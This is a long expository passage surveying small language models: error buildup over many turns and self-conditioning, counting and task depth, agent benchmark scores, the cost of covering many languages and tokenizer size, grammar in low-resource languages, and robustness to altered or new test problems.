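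In one test of many turns, Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion answered without written reasoning. All but the two 4-billion models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish within the range tested.

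Sinha and colleagues found that the models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when the models received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models seem to have difficulty keeping track of a changing total while doing something else.

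It is less clear why size helps, since the task requires no stored knowledge and even fairly small models can do a single step. Sinha and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models have redundant internal circuits whose errors average out. They tried to imitate this by having Gemma 3 12B produce several answers per turn and taking the majority. This helped only a little, and the model still did worse than a larger one.

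Written reasoning helped far more. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words in one turn and measured the most words each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, which has about 670 billion parameters, could not reach that accuracy with even four words. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, reached it with more than 100.

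| Frontier model of 2025, with thinking | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The error rates in the last column come from the horizon formula. On a single-step test, all four models would score above 99.8%, so the eighteenfold difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be barely visible.

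Model size still matters when models reason in writing. Written reasoning let even the 4-billion-parameter models handle two words per turn, which none of the seven models could do without it. But at ten words per turn, the larger models again lasted longer. Sinha and colleagues warn that these are observations about existing models and that training on the task itself might change the results. The size effect is therefore evidence of a gap under the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 training recipes, but the experiment can't show whether better training would close it.

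### The effect of earlier mistakes

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. Long contexts could explain this, but a model might also make more mistakes because its context already contains some. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that either all were correct or a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

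Both explanations were right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a fully correct history, and it fell further when the history contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns in pre-training to continue a text the way it began, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Increasing model size solved only the long-context part of the problem. Larger models did better at turn 100 when the history was correct, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but even those got worse when the history contained errors. Thinking mode prevented this decline in Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. A larger thinking model still lasted longer on the harder version of the task.

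Thinking may help because reinforcement learning rewards a correct result regardless of the earlier text. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started afresh, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. Prompting Gemma 3 to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, since the checks introduced new errors and used up the context.

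Removing old turns from the context did help models running without thinking. This works for a running total, because the model needs only the latest value. But an agent repairing software may need something it read 50 turns earlier, so a harness would have to select what to keep.

Self-conditioning can't explain the short horizons in the basic experiment, though. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the history contains no errors for the model to imitate. The horizon therefore depends on how reliable the model is with an error-free history. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where a mistake can be repaired, because it makes the model less reliable after a mistake, when it needs to recover.

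Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent tests. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled it. One agent, for instance, kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on judgement, since an agent may also repeat an action because it can't find a better one.

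### Counting without notes

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested how far 205 models could count identical items in a row. A model can write down a running total and reread it later, but its place in such a row is harder to record because it can't easily tell which item a note refers to. For each model, the paper estimated the longest row at which it still gave the exact count more often than not. The median was 50 items and the maximum 627. Turning thinking on left the median unchanged across 77 models, although it helped most models with a different task, tracking objects as they swap places.

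Counting capacity had a correlation of 0.69 with total parameters across the 103 models of known size, and active parameters added no further information once the total was known. Counting capacity also correlated with METR's time horizon after controlling for general capability, but Dai and Fan found this by screening 66 benchmarks, and the result covers only 24 models. They stress that they have not shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks. An agent can also count with a short program. The correlation with size hints that a model's ability to track a task silently may depend on its parameter count, but it is weak evidence about what a small agent with good tools can do.

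### Steps that depend on one another

An agent may take many turns on a task that could be done in fewer. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands, reads the output and chooses the next command. They distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it requires, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. Renaming a thousand files is a lot of work but has little depth, since one script can do it. Repairing an unfamiliar program may be very deep even if it requires few operations.

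Huang and colleagues estimated a task's depth, meaning the number of turns it needs, by telling two models how many turns they had and lowering the limit until both failed. In four automatically generated collections, 94% of the solved tasks needed at most three turns. One collection had a reported average of more than 16 turns, but its median task needed only one. A small model could therefore score well on supposedly long tasks by writing a single good script. In two collections of tasks that people had written or reviewed, deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after allowing for the amount of work.

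Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks, most of them with six segments. Each segment contains at least one step where the usual method fails, and later segments build on earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a segment 88% of the time on average, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, these rates became 47% and 16%, so a 14-point gap per segment became a nearly threefold gap in complete runs. Successful runs took about 40 turns, so the difference per turn would be only about 98% against 96% reliability.

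The agreement with the formula (0.88⁶ is about 0.46 and 0.74⁶ about 0.16) is not evidence that failures are independent, because it follows from how the rates are calculated. Each rate is a geometric mean of the chances of passing a segment among runs that reached it, and the product of those chances is always the share of runs that pass every segment. None of the six models tested is known to be small. The results illustrate how a modest difference in reliability on each segment grows over a long task, and they show that frontier models still fail more than half of such tasks.

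### Short tool use and long planning

Small models' scores vary enormously between agent tests. Qwen reports these results for its two small models and for two larger thinking models of the previous generation:

| Test | What the agent does | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Serves a simulated customer | 79.9 | 79.1 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
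| BFCL v4 | Calls functions, searches the web, uses a memory | 50.3 | 66.1 | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| VITA-Bench | Handles delivery, restaurant and travel requests | 22.0 | 29.8 | 14.1 | 29.5 |
| DeepPlanning | Plans trips and purchases within constraints | 17.6 | 18.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

On OSWorld-Verified, where the agent operates a desktop computer, Qwen3.5-4B scores 35.6 and Qwen3.5-9B scores 41.8. The smaller model completes four out of five customer-service tasks but fails almost two thirds of the desktop tasks and more than four fifths of the planning tasks.

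The number of turns is probably part of the reason. Li and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet took an average of 3.8 turns on the multi-turn tasks in an earlier version of BFCL and 26.8 on Toolathlon, their own benchmark, which uses 32 real applications. A model that gets each turn right 97% of the time would complete 89% of tasks with 3.8 turns but only 44% of those with 26.8. Long tasks were hard for large models too, and the best model on Toolathlon in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6%.

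Planning also requires the model to find a good sequence of actions, and doubling the number of parameters barely improved this ability. From Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-9B, errors fall by 32% on BFCL, by about 10% on VITA-Bench and OSWorld-Verified, and by less than 1% on DeepPlanning. The previous generation's 80-billion-parameter model scores only 0.4 on DeepPlanning, so its much larger size did not help under the older training recipe. With the newer recipe, much smaller models score higher, but still only about 18. These results don't show whether fixing the remaining failures would take better training, a much larger model or both.

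Gemma 4's score on τ²-bench rises steeply with size, but Qwen3.5-4B scores higher than even the 31-billion-parameter Gemma. This suggests that a few billion parameters are enough for the test and that Gemma's small models lacked the right training, although the two developers may not have run the test in the same way. Qwen corrected the airline tasks as Anthropic had proposed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The test's simulated customer is also a language model, and the choice of that model can affect the scores. Qwen applied the same corrections to every model in its table, so its comparison with its own older models is more dependable than one with Gemma.

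A high score on τ²-bench also doesn't carry over to a harder test in the same series. Liquid AI ran five small models on τ³-Bench Banking, and all scored between 3 and 6. Qwen3.5-4B got 5.45 and Qwen3.5-9B got 5.15. If the only difference were length, a banking task would need about 13 times as many steps as a τ²-bench task to reduce success from 80% to 5%. The banking tasks probably also require something the models do badly. Qwen trained its models with reinforcement learning in many agent environments, which may have resembled τ²-bench more closely than the banking test.

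LFM3-1.7B is the clearest example of a very small model that is good at short tool use. By Liquid AI's figures, it leads Qwen3.5-9B by nearly nine points on BFCL v4, but the lead shrinks to about five with Qwen's own score of 66.1 for the larger model. On WebArena-Verified, which tests website use, LFM3-1.7B scores 38.42 and Qwen3.5-9B scores 28.94, according to Liquid AI's figures in ASCII.jp, so the smaller model still fails most of the tasks.

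### Better training at the same size

Training can improve tool use substantially without adding parameters. Liquid AI's two latest 3.1-billion-parameter vision models differ by 33 points on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use in conversation. In *CloudSurf-4B-FC*, CloudSurf Software fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, which stores about 8 billion parameters, to call functions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,272 runs in which larger models worked on the team's deep terminal tasks, then tested it on two other sets of terminal tasks.

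| Model | Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI's 3.1-billion vision model | New generation | ToolSandbox | 26.4 | 59.5 |
| Liquid AI's 3.1-billion vision model | New generation | BFCL v4 | 20.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Fine-tuning | BFCL v4 | 34.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | OpenThoughts-TBLite | 3.4 | 9.1 |

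Fine-tuning raised the Gemma model's BFCL scores from 19% to 43% on tasks with several turns, from 7% to 48% on web search and from 17% to 42% on memory use. Standard single calls improved less, from 84% to 87%, and the model became slightly worse at recognising when no tool fits. CloudSurf Software averaged three training runs and published the raw results, and the gain is far larger than the differences between runs.

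But the size of the gain depends on which baseline score is used. Liquid AI measured 46.4 for the unmodified Gemma model, almost 12 points more than CloudSurf Software did. Against that baseline, the gain is only nine points. The fine-tuning also targeted function calling, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at agent work in general.

Newer small models can outperform larger, older ones. In *Introducing LFM3* (2026), Liquid AI reports that LFM3-1.7B outperforms LFM2.5-2.6B with 35% fewer parameters, scoring 14.5 points higher on BFCL v4. The score Liquid AI reported for Qwen3.5-9B rose by only 2.7 points between the two models' announcements, so changes in the test setup probably explain only a small part of the difference.

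The terminal results are much less encouraging. Fine-tuning nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's success rate on one test and more than doubled it on the other, and the fine-tuned model did better than the original with thinking on. But it still failed at least nine tasks in ten. This was one round of imitation learning on a 2025 model with fairly few examples, so stronger training might improve the results much more. So far, small models have clearly improved at short tool use but are not yet reliable on long, deep tasks.

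### Are small models enough for agents?

In 2025 Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued that small models are good enough for most of the calls an agent makes, and much cheaper. Most calls are narrow tasks, such as choosing a tool, extracting a date or summarising a result in a fixed format. A developer can record the calls that a large model handles, group them by type and fine-tune a small model for each common type, leaving the rest to the large model. Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents.

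The results on short tool use support much of this argument. LFM3-1.7B can call functions more accurately than a model more than five times its size, and fine-tuning greatly improved Gemma 4 E4B on the kind of call that Belcak and colleagues have in mind. Their proposal also doesn't depend on one small model holding many skills, because each specialist needs only a few. Its success therefore would not show that a single small model can do everything the whole system does.

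The share of calls a small model can take over poorly predicts the share of jobs that will succeed. Suppose a job needs 30 correct calls. A large model that gets each call right 99.8% of the time completes 94% of jobs. If a small model takes over 21 of the calls with 98% reliability, the system completes only 64%.

Checking can make up the difference. If the harness catches 90% of the small model's mistakes and passes those calls to the large model, the success rate returns to about 94%. This seems achievable for many narrow calls, because a program can detect an invalid date or a failed test. Misunderstood error messages and poor plans are much harder to detect automatically, so a developer has most reason to leave decisions involving them to the large model.

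## Covering many languages

The tests in the previous sections are mostly in English. Models score lower on the same questions in other languages, and in languages with little text online they can fail at basic grammar. Each language a model covers also takes up some of its parameters, and small models have fewer to spare.

### Why languages compete for parameters

Text in one language can help a multilingual model with another, because some knowledge, such as the steps of a proof or the boiling point of water, is the same in both. Researchers call this transfer. But each language also has its own words, irregular forms and idioms, as well as facts that people write about mainly in that language. The model has to store these separately, so at a fixed size, whatever it stores for one language leaves less room for the others.

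In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages to a model at first helped those with little text, but then made the model worse overall. They called this the curse of multilinguality, and found that the decline was smaller in a larger model.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured how training on one language affects performance in another, using 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. In some experiments, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of two languages and counted the tokens it needed to predict one of them as well as a monolingual model trained on 42 billion tokens. If the other language neither helped nor hurt, the bilingual model would need 84 billion, because half its tokens are in the other language. The average scores imply about 94 billion for languages that share a script and 100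 billion for languages that don't, so the typical pair interferes slightly. Closely related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help each other. Interference also shrinks as models get larger, as one would expect if languages compete for a model's capacity. But they measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training runs.

To find out how much room more languages need, they extended the usual scaling law:

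L(K, N, D) = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. The fit gave a positive φ (0.11), so the penalty for limited size grows with each added language. It also gave a negative ψ (−0.04), which means each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model trains on others too.

Suppose a developer wants to cover four times as many languages without making the model worse at any of them. According to the formula, this takes the least compute with 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% fewer tokens per language. In general, multiplying the number of languages by r requires r^(φ/α) times as many parameters, and the published figures imply that φ/α is about 0.24. A model for 50 languages, the most in these experiments, would then need about 2.6 times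 as many parameters as a monolingual one. If Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4.7 billion parameters, covered 50 languages equally, it would be equivalent in each to a monolingual model with about 1.8 billion.

Covering more languages increases the size-related part of a frontier model's loss by the same proportion, but that part is much smaller to begin with. Based on the figures, α is about 0.45, so covering 50 languages would add roughly ten times as much loss to a model with 5 billion parameters as to one with a trillion. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models it is based on, which have at most 8 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training text, but developers usually include far more English, which preserves performance in English at the expense of other languages.

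### Vocabulary and the length of text

Part of the cost is easy to count. Qwen gives Qwen3.5-4B a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and stores 2,560 numbers for each, so the table holds

248,320 × 2,560 ≈ 636 million parameters

This is 16% of the 4 billion parameters in the model's name, or 14% of the 4.7 billion it actually has. It uses the same table to read tokens and to calculate the probabilities of the next token. Qwen3.5-9B has 4,096 numbers per token, and Qwen does not list its input and output tables as shared. If they are separate, they hold about 2 billion parameters, or 21% of the model. Tables of that size would take up 0.2% of a trillion-parameter model.

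A smaller vocabulary would save parameters, and the 64,000 tokens that Longpre and colleagues used would need only 164 million at Qwen3.5-4B's width. But it would also split text into more tokens. A tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, typically starts from single bytes and merges the sequences that occur most often in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. Common English words become single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay in pieces. Hindi and Amharic characters also start in more pieces, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for each of them and one for an English letter. If Qwen3.5's vocabulary were split evenly among its 201 claimed languages, each would get about 1,200 tokens, although languages with the same script can share many of them.

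If a text takes three times as many tokens in some language as in English, reading it takes at least three times as much computation and a key-value cache three times as large. Qwen3.5-4B's advertised context would hold about 67,000 words of that language, compared with 200,000 words of English. For a model that becomes unreliable beyond 32,000 tokens, the limit is about 24,000 words in English but only 8,000 in the other language. Small models often have shorter effective contexts than frontier models, so the extra tokens cause them problems sooner.

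### The drop from English

MMLU-ProX translates the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, which is in English, so the difference between a model's two scores shows roughly how much it loses by leaving English. INCLUDE instead takes its questions from local exams, which also require regional knowledge. WMT24++ tests translation. Qwen reports all four tests for its small models and several larger ones:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-ProX, 29 languages | Drop | INCLUDE | WMT24++, 55 languages |
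|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 79.1 | 71.5 | 7.6 | 71.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.5 | 76.3 | 6.2 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.8 | 67.3 | 7.5 | 65.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80.9 | 69.1 | 11.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 78.3 | 57.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.8 | 74.5 | 6.3 | 74.0 | 74.4 |

Moving from English to other languages lowers Qwen3.5-4B's score by 1.4 points more than Qwen3.5-9B's, but the smaller model also makes more mistakes in English. The proportional increase in errors is about the same, 36% for the 4B model and 35% for the 9B. In the previous generation, errors increase by 62% for the 30-billion-parameter model and 53% for the 80-billion one. Between these two generations, better training reduced the loss in other languages far more than additional parameters did.

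The ranking changes on INCLUDE. Qwen3.5-9B beats the older 80-billion-parameter model by 2.7 points on MMLU-ProX's translated questions but trails it by 2.7 on INCLUDE's local ones. Qwen3.5-4B also beats the older 30-billion model on MMLU-ProX and loses to it on INCLUDE. This pattern would make sense if local facts take up parameters and general reasoning carries over between languages. But GPT-OSS-120B scores below Qwen3.5-9B on INCLUDE, so a large model doesn't necessarily know more about the places where other languages are spoken, because its developer also has to train it on the right text.

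Understanding a language is easier than writing it. A model can miss a word in a multiple-choice question and still pick the right answer, but when it writes, it has to produce every word in the correct form. On the translation benchmark WMT24++, Qwen3.5-4B trails Qwen3.5-9B by 6 points and GPT-OSS-120B by almost 8. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-ProX, it trails GPT-OSS-120B by only 3. GPT-OSS-20B translates slightly better than Qwen3.5-4B, although it does clearly worse on both exams. Size does not guarantee good translation, since the 80-billion-parameter model has the lowest score of all.

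Qwen had another model, XCOMET-XXL, score translations of a harder subset of WMT24++. The scores are therefore estimates of quality, not percentages of correct answers, and their accuracy in each language depends on how well XCOMET-XXL handles that language. The table compares small models with larger open ones but includes no closed frontier model, so it doesn't show how far small models are from the best.

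### Languages with little text

An average over 29 or 55 languages can hide complete failure in a few of them. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) gives separate results for 101 languages. Its test, MultiBLiMP, has 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in the form of one word, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

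The table below shows the results for several of Google's models before post-training, along with the amount of text in each language in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

| Language | Tokens in Common Crawl | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 100 billion | 98.7 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
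| Hungarian | 1–100 billion | 90.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 98.6 |
| Estonian | 1–100 billion | 76.7 | 88.5 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 93.8 |
| Northern Kurdish | 10 million–1 billion | 71.0 | 80.9 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Komi-Zyrian | up to 10 million | 58.1 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 70.6 | 62.5 | 67.8 |
| Erzya | up to 10 million | 56.5 | 54.5 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 55.8 |

Size helps most with languages that have a moderate amount of text. Gemma 3 27B outscores the 1B model by half a point in English, 18 points in Estonian and 20 in Northern Kurdish. In Erzya, a language of central Russia, all the models score close to chance. Li's tiers of increasingly obscure facts showed the same pattern.

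These differences can matter a lot in writing. If the models chose each verb form as reliably as they do in the test, Gemma 3 4B would get every verb right in 12% of Northern Kurdish texts with ten verbs, and Gemma 3 27B in 40%.

The Gemma 3 results don't isolate the effect of size, though, because the larger models were also trained on more text. Google used 4 trillion tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model, 12 trillion for the 12-billion one and 14 trillion for the 27-billion one. The 12- and 27-billion models, trained on similar amounts of text, differ by less than a point in Estonian and Northern Kurdish. Newer training has also made up for much of the difference in size. Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion stored parameters, comes within 3 points of Gemma 3 27B in all six of these languages, though it trails by about 9 points in two others, Faroese and Scottish Gaelic.

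A few results do seem to be caused by the models' small size. In Komi-Zyrian, Qwen3.5's models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters all score between 58% and 59%, while the 35-billion-parameter model scores 82%. The larger model learned something from that small amount of text that the smaller ones did not learn or could not use. It is unknown whether Qwen trained all of them on the same text.

No model does well overall on the languages with at most 10 million tokens. The largest models from six families average between 62% and 69%. These averages need careful reading because the group includes extinct languages such as Hittite and Gothic, and some test sets are tiny, with only nine pairs for Tupinambá. MultiBLiMP also tests only agreement, such as between subject and verb, so a model can score well on it and still write poorly.

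### Knowledge that models have but don't use

Chen and Jumelet also asked post-trained models which of two sentences was correct, with thinking turned off. Compared with measuring which sentence the models preferred, accuracy fell from 74% to 54% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, from 78% to 68% for Qwen3.5-4B, and only from 82% to 80% for the 35-billion-parameter model. Size thus affects a model's ability to answer questions about grammar much more than its preference for grammatical sentences. Thinking might help the small models, but nobody has tested that on MultiBLiMP.

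A short cue can bring out some of the missing ability. Chen and Jumelet put a sentence like "This is a sentence in German", written in the language being tested, before each test sentence. This raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B's base model from 78% to 83%. Across models, the cue helped most in languages with little text. A small model's score without such a cue is therefore a poor measure of what it has stored.

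Post-training can make a model's grammar worse, especially in less common languages. To compare models, Chen and Jumelet divided the drop in accuracy by the base model's lead over guessing:

loss = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50%)

On average, Gemma 4 31B loses 31% of its lead after post-training. Its accuracy falls from 86% to 76%, below that of the Gemma 3 1B base model. It learned the grammar in pre-training, so it had enough parameters. Part of the measured loss may come from the chat format in which Chen and Jumelet tested post-trained models. But the format alone wouldn't easily explain why, among sentences on which the base models were equally confident, post-trained models were much more likely to fail in the languages with the least text than in those with the most.

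### A small model built for breadth

The Canadian company Cohere has tried different balances between how many languages its models cover and how well they perform in each. Its *Aya Model* (2024) covered 101 languages with 13 billion parameters. The next model, Aya-23, covered only 23. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) reports that the team reduced the number because it had found that covering so many languages hurt performance. In 2026 Cohere increased the number to 70 with Tiny Aya, a much smaller model with 3.35 billion parameters.

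In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Üstün and colleagues (2026) describe a pre-trained base model, a general version with balanced post-training and three regional versions. They claim state-of-the-art translation, strong understanding and good writing in the languages covered. Each regional version devotes more of its post-training to its own set of languages, but all three start from a base trained on all 70, so the languages still compete during pre-training.

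In Chen and Jumelet's independent results, Tiny Aya's base model averages 76.7% over the 101 languages, slightly below Gemma 3 1B. But it does very well for its size in several of them. It scores 98.2% in Hungarian and 91.5% in Estonian, higher than Gemma 3 4B in both. Even the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scores only 90.0% in Estonian. Tiny Aya does much worse in Northern Kurdish, at 59.4%, and in Icelandic, at 69.5%, where Gemma 3 1B scores 82.7%. Cohere probably didn't train it on either language.

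That can't be the whole explanation, because Tiny Aya scores only 67.0% in Hindi, where Gemma 3 1B scores 96.4%. South Asia is one of the regions Cohere targets, so the low score may be due to a fault in the test setup. Chen and Jumelet conclude that Tiny Aya still strongly favours languages with a lot of text. But it loses only 1.4% of its lead over guessing in post-training, the smallest loss among the largest models from each of the six families. Cohere's emphasis on balanced post-training may be the reason.

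Tiny Aya's broad language coverage also came with a short input limit. Cohere Labs lists 8,000 tokens for the base model, compared with 262,000 for Qwen3.5-4B. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) raised the limit to 32,000 tokens by mixing longer texts into the last part of pre-training, then trained the model to reason in the language of the question.

Another version reasons in English. According to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*, it learned from English reasoning about questions in 44 other languages. A small model can then use the same reasoning skills for all of them, though it still has to understand questions and write answers in each language. Its training examples in more than 20 further languages contain no reasoning.

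### Claimed coverage, data and capacity

Qwen claims that Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, and Google DeepMind claims that it pre-trained Gemma 4 on over 140. The published tests cover far fewer. MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages, WMT24++ covers 55, and MultiBLiMP covers 101, including some that no one speaks any more. Listing a language shows that the developer included some text in it, but not that the model can answer a question or write a letter in it.

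For languages with very little text, the main problem seems to be data. Repeating the same text helps less and less, as Longpre and colleagues already saw with Hindi and Swahili. Training a separate small model for each language wouldn't solve the problem either. In their comparison, a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on one language overtook a fine-tuned multilingual model only after 144 to 283 billion tokens. Reaching that point with a billion tokens of text would mean repeating it well over a hundred times. For such languages, the benefit of sharing a model with other languages outweighs the harm from competition for its parameters.

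Capacity matters more for languages with enough text to learn from. The scaling law predicts that a small model could do better in each of these languages if it covered fewer of them, and Tiny Aya's results in Estonian and Hungarian show how good a 3-billion-parameter model can be in languages its developers chose to support. Local facts are a harder problem because they take up capacity in any language, and a model can't learn them through transfer if no other language records them.

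A larger model alone won't close the gap between English and other languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested agents in 11 languages with four Qwen3.5 models of 27 to 397 billion parameters. The largest had the highest average success rate, 20.0%, but the gap between languages did not close. All four models are far above the sizes at which languages should compete most for parameters, so the gap probably has more to do with training. Small models likely have both problems, but the ATLAS formula suggests that the one due to size is moderate, since covering four times as many languages would take 1.4 times the parameters if there is enough text to train on.

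## Problems unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability to solve problems that differ in some important way from those a model was trained on. If P is the range of problems in the training data and Q is the range of problems in a test, a simple measure of how much the difference hurts is

gap = accuracy on P − accuracy on Q

The gap is hard to interpret because developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to guess what P contained. K2 Horizon is an exception, since anyone can search its training data. The problems in Q may also be harder, which would lower accuracy even for a model that generalises perfectly.

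Researchers can test a model on altered versions of known problems, problems written after its training ended, or a type of task it never trained on. A model that has memorised answers will fail on altered problems. A model that has learned a field's standard methods can solve altered problems and many newly written ones, but it may still fail at an unfamiliar type of task.

### Altered versions of known problems

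In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark by changing the names and numbers in 100 school arithmetic problems to make 50 variants of each. The 25 models they tested generally scored lower on the variants than on the originals, which they took as a sign that language models do not really reason. They also tested adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the kiwis were smaller than average. The score of Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, fell the most, by about 65%. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time, fell by 17.5%.

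MATH-Perturb (Kaixuan Huang et al., 2025) altered 279 difficult competition problems. In the hard version, a small change to each problem makes the original method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on these than on the original problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower, often because the models still used the original method. Both were strong reasoning models at the time, so this weakness isn't limited to small models, though some of the drop may be because the altered problems are harder.

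The drops caused by changing only names and numbers have not held up well. GSM-Symbolic compared 5,000 variants with only 100 originals, and on 100 independent questions a model with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score anywhere from 72% to 88%. A drop of a few points can easily be chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open models and fitted

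log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁·variant + u

where "variant" is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty that an original shares with its 50 variants. The effect of alteration, β₁, was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models.

The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues claimed otherwise. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for number size, half of the remaining significant effects disappeared. They also tried four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short Python function so that the computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant in any of these four formats.

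The drop remained significant in at least one format for Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Phi-3.5-mini. These are the smallest of the eight models, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, while the other five have 7 to 9 billion. This might mean very small models are more fragile, but other models of the same size showed no significant drop to begin with, and the result for Phi-3.5-mini only just reached significance. Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant clauses, so their work does not challenge the much larger drops that those clauses caused in the models of 2024.

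Stronger models now cope better with altered problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies several kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 arithmetic problems. The stronger models mostly handled changes to structure, format and wording, but did badly on questions with an impossible premise. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a method for generating new variants for every test, which keeps developers from training on them. The method leaves each problem's final answer unchanged to avoid having to check new answers, so a model that has memorised the original answer might still benefit.

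No similar study seems to cover current small thinking models, such as the Qwen3.5 family, at several sizes. The drops from 2024 are therefore poor evidence about how today's small models handle altered problems.

### New problems of a familiar kind

LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems along with their dates, so that testers can select those published after a model's training ended. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) also produces new problems at known dates. Qwen reports these scores:

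| Model | HMMT, February 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | Change | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.0 | 76.8 | +2.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.2 | 82.9 | −0.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.7 | 81.8 | +5.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.1 | 73.8 | +10.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 73.7 | 81.2 | +7.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 82.7 |

Qwen3.5-4B trails GPT-OSS-20B by 3 to 5 points in mathematics but by 19 in programming. The programming problems, from version 6 of LiveCodeBench, date from spring 2025 or earlier. Qwen3.5-4B came out in March 2026, so its training data could include them. Its low programming score is therefore better evidence of its programming skill than of how it handles new problems.

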